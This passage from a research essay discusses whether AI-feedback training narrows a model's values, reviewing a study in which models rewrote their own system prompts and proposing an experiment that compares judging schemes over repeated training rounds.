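Pang and colleagues came close to a second cycle when they ran MATRIX again on the fully trained model, which raised its win rate over the starting model from 93.3% to 95.6%. This win rate measures the quality of answers to harmful questions. No one appears to have published measurements of how a model's value judgments vary over several rounds of simulated social feedback, or of self-rewarding or AI-feedback training more generally.

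### Rewriting prompts instead of training

The closest experiment on values changed the models' prompts instead of training them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced by newer versions.

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, revised it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model had no goal, while in others its instruction was to make itself happier or to create a better version of itself. There were 54 runs, three for each combination of model and instruction. Most could last up to 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

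Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. They were usually there in the first version and remained in later ones, including in the longest run. No model adopted a value such as deception or the pursuit of power.

Other values were less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt at some point lost at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). GPT-4o and Gemini kept replacing old terms with new ones, while the Claude models tended to shorten their prompts. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A short prompt may still produce the same behaviour, so a missing word does not prove that the value is gone.

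Final prompts written by the same model were also more alike than those written by different models, with an average overlap in value words of 0.59 compared with 0.48. They were closest to the values that the same model gave when asked directly. This fits the theory of return to the prior, since an unchanged model rewrote the prompt each time and could restore values lost in earlier rewrites. But training changes the model, so a value lost in one round may not be available in the next.

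The study also measured the wording of prompts rather than the behavior of models. Stroganov compared answers written with GPT-4o's prompts before and after 20 of its changes, and a blind judge could not reliably tell which answers were better for any of the changes. Stable wording in those prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model's behavior stays the same.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on value narrowing would repeat the whole cycle of scenes, judgments and training, perhaps ten times, and test the model after every round. It could use a medium-sized open model and the 550 contested questions from *Value Drifts*. With 200 sampled answers per question, a position taken in 30% of the answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Averaging over a hundred independent questions reduces the error to about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect a slow decline.

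The main comparison would be between different ways of judging:

1. no judge, with the model learning from a random sample of its own answers;
2. one judge without a persona;
3. twenty personas of one model, with their scores averaged;
4. the same twenty personas, with one chosen at random for each decision;
5. twenty judges fine-tuned on the ratings of real people who disagree, also taking turns.

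Each version should run with and without a fixed share of human-written answers. If taking turns preserved more variety than averaging, the personas would count, at least to some extent, as several judges. If only the judges based on real people preserved variety, their disagreement would have to come from outside the model.

Further runs could identify the cause of any narrowing, because the three processes respond differently to changes in the set-up.

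| Change | Sampling loss | Return to the prior | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random samples | A different view may win | Same result | Same result |
| A starting model that leans the other way | The other view usually wins | Same result if each round retrains the same fresh model | Same result, if both views still occur |
| A different judge | No consistent effect | No effect | A different view may win |
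| A different model in training | No consistent effect | The result follows the new model's prior | Same result |

Narrowing can affect both what a model says by default and which views it can represent, so the tests need two parts. After each round, the model would answer the questions in its own voice, then explain the views of people who disagree. People who hold those views would judge whether they recognised them in the explanations. A model that stops volunteering a minority view but can still explain it well has narrowed much less than one that can only caricature it.

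The questions should also include some with clear answers, such as whether to help someone rob a bank. The training is meant to produce agreement on those. Narrowing would be a concern if the model's answers also became unanimous on questions that people still disagree about.
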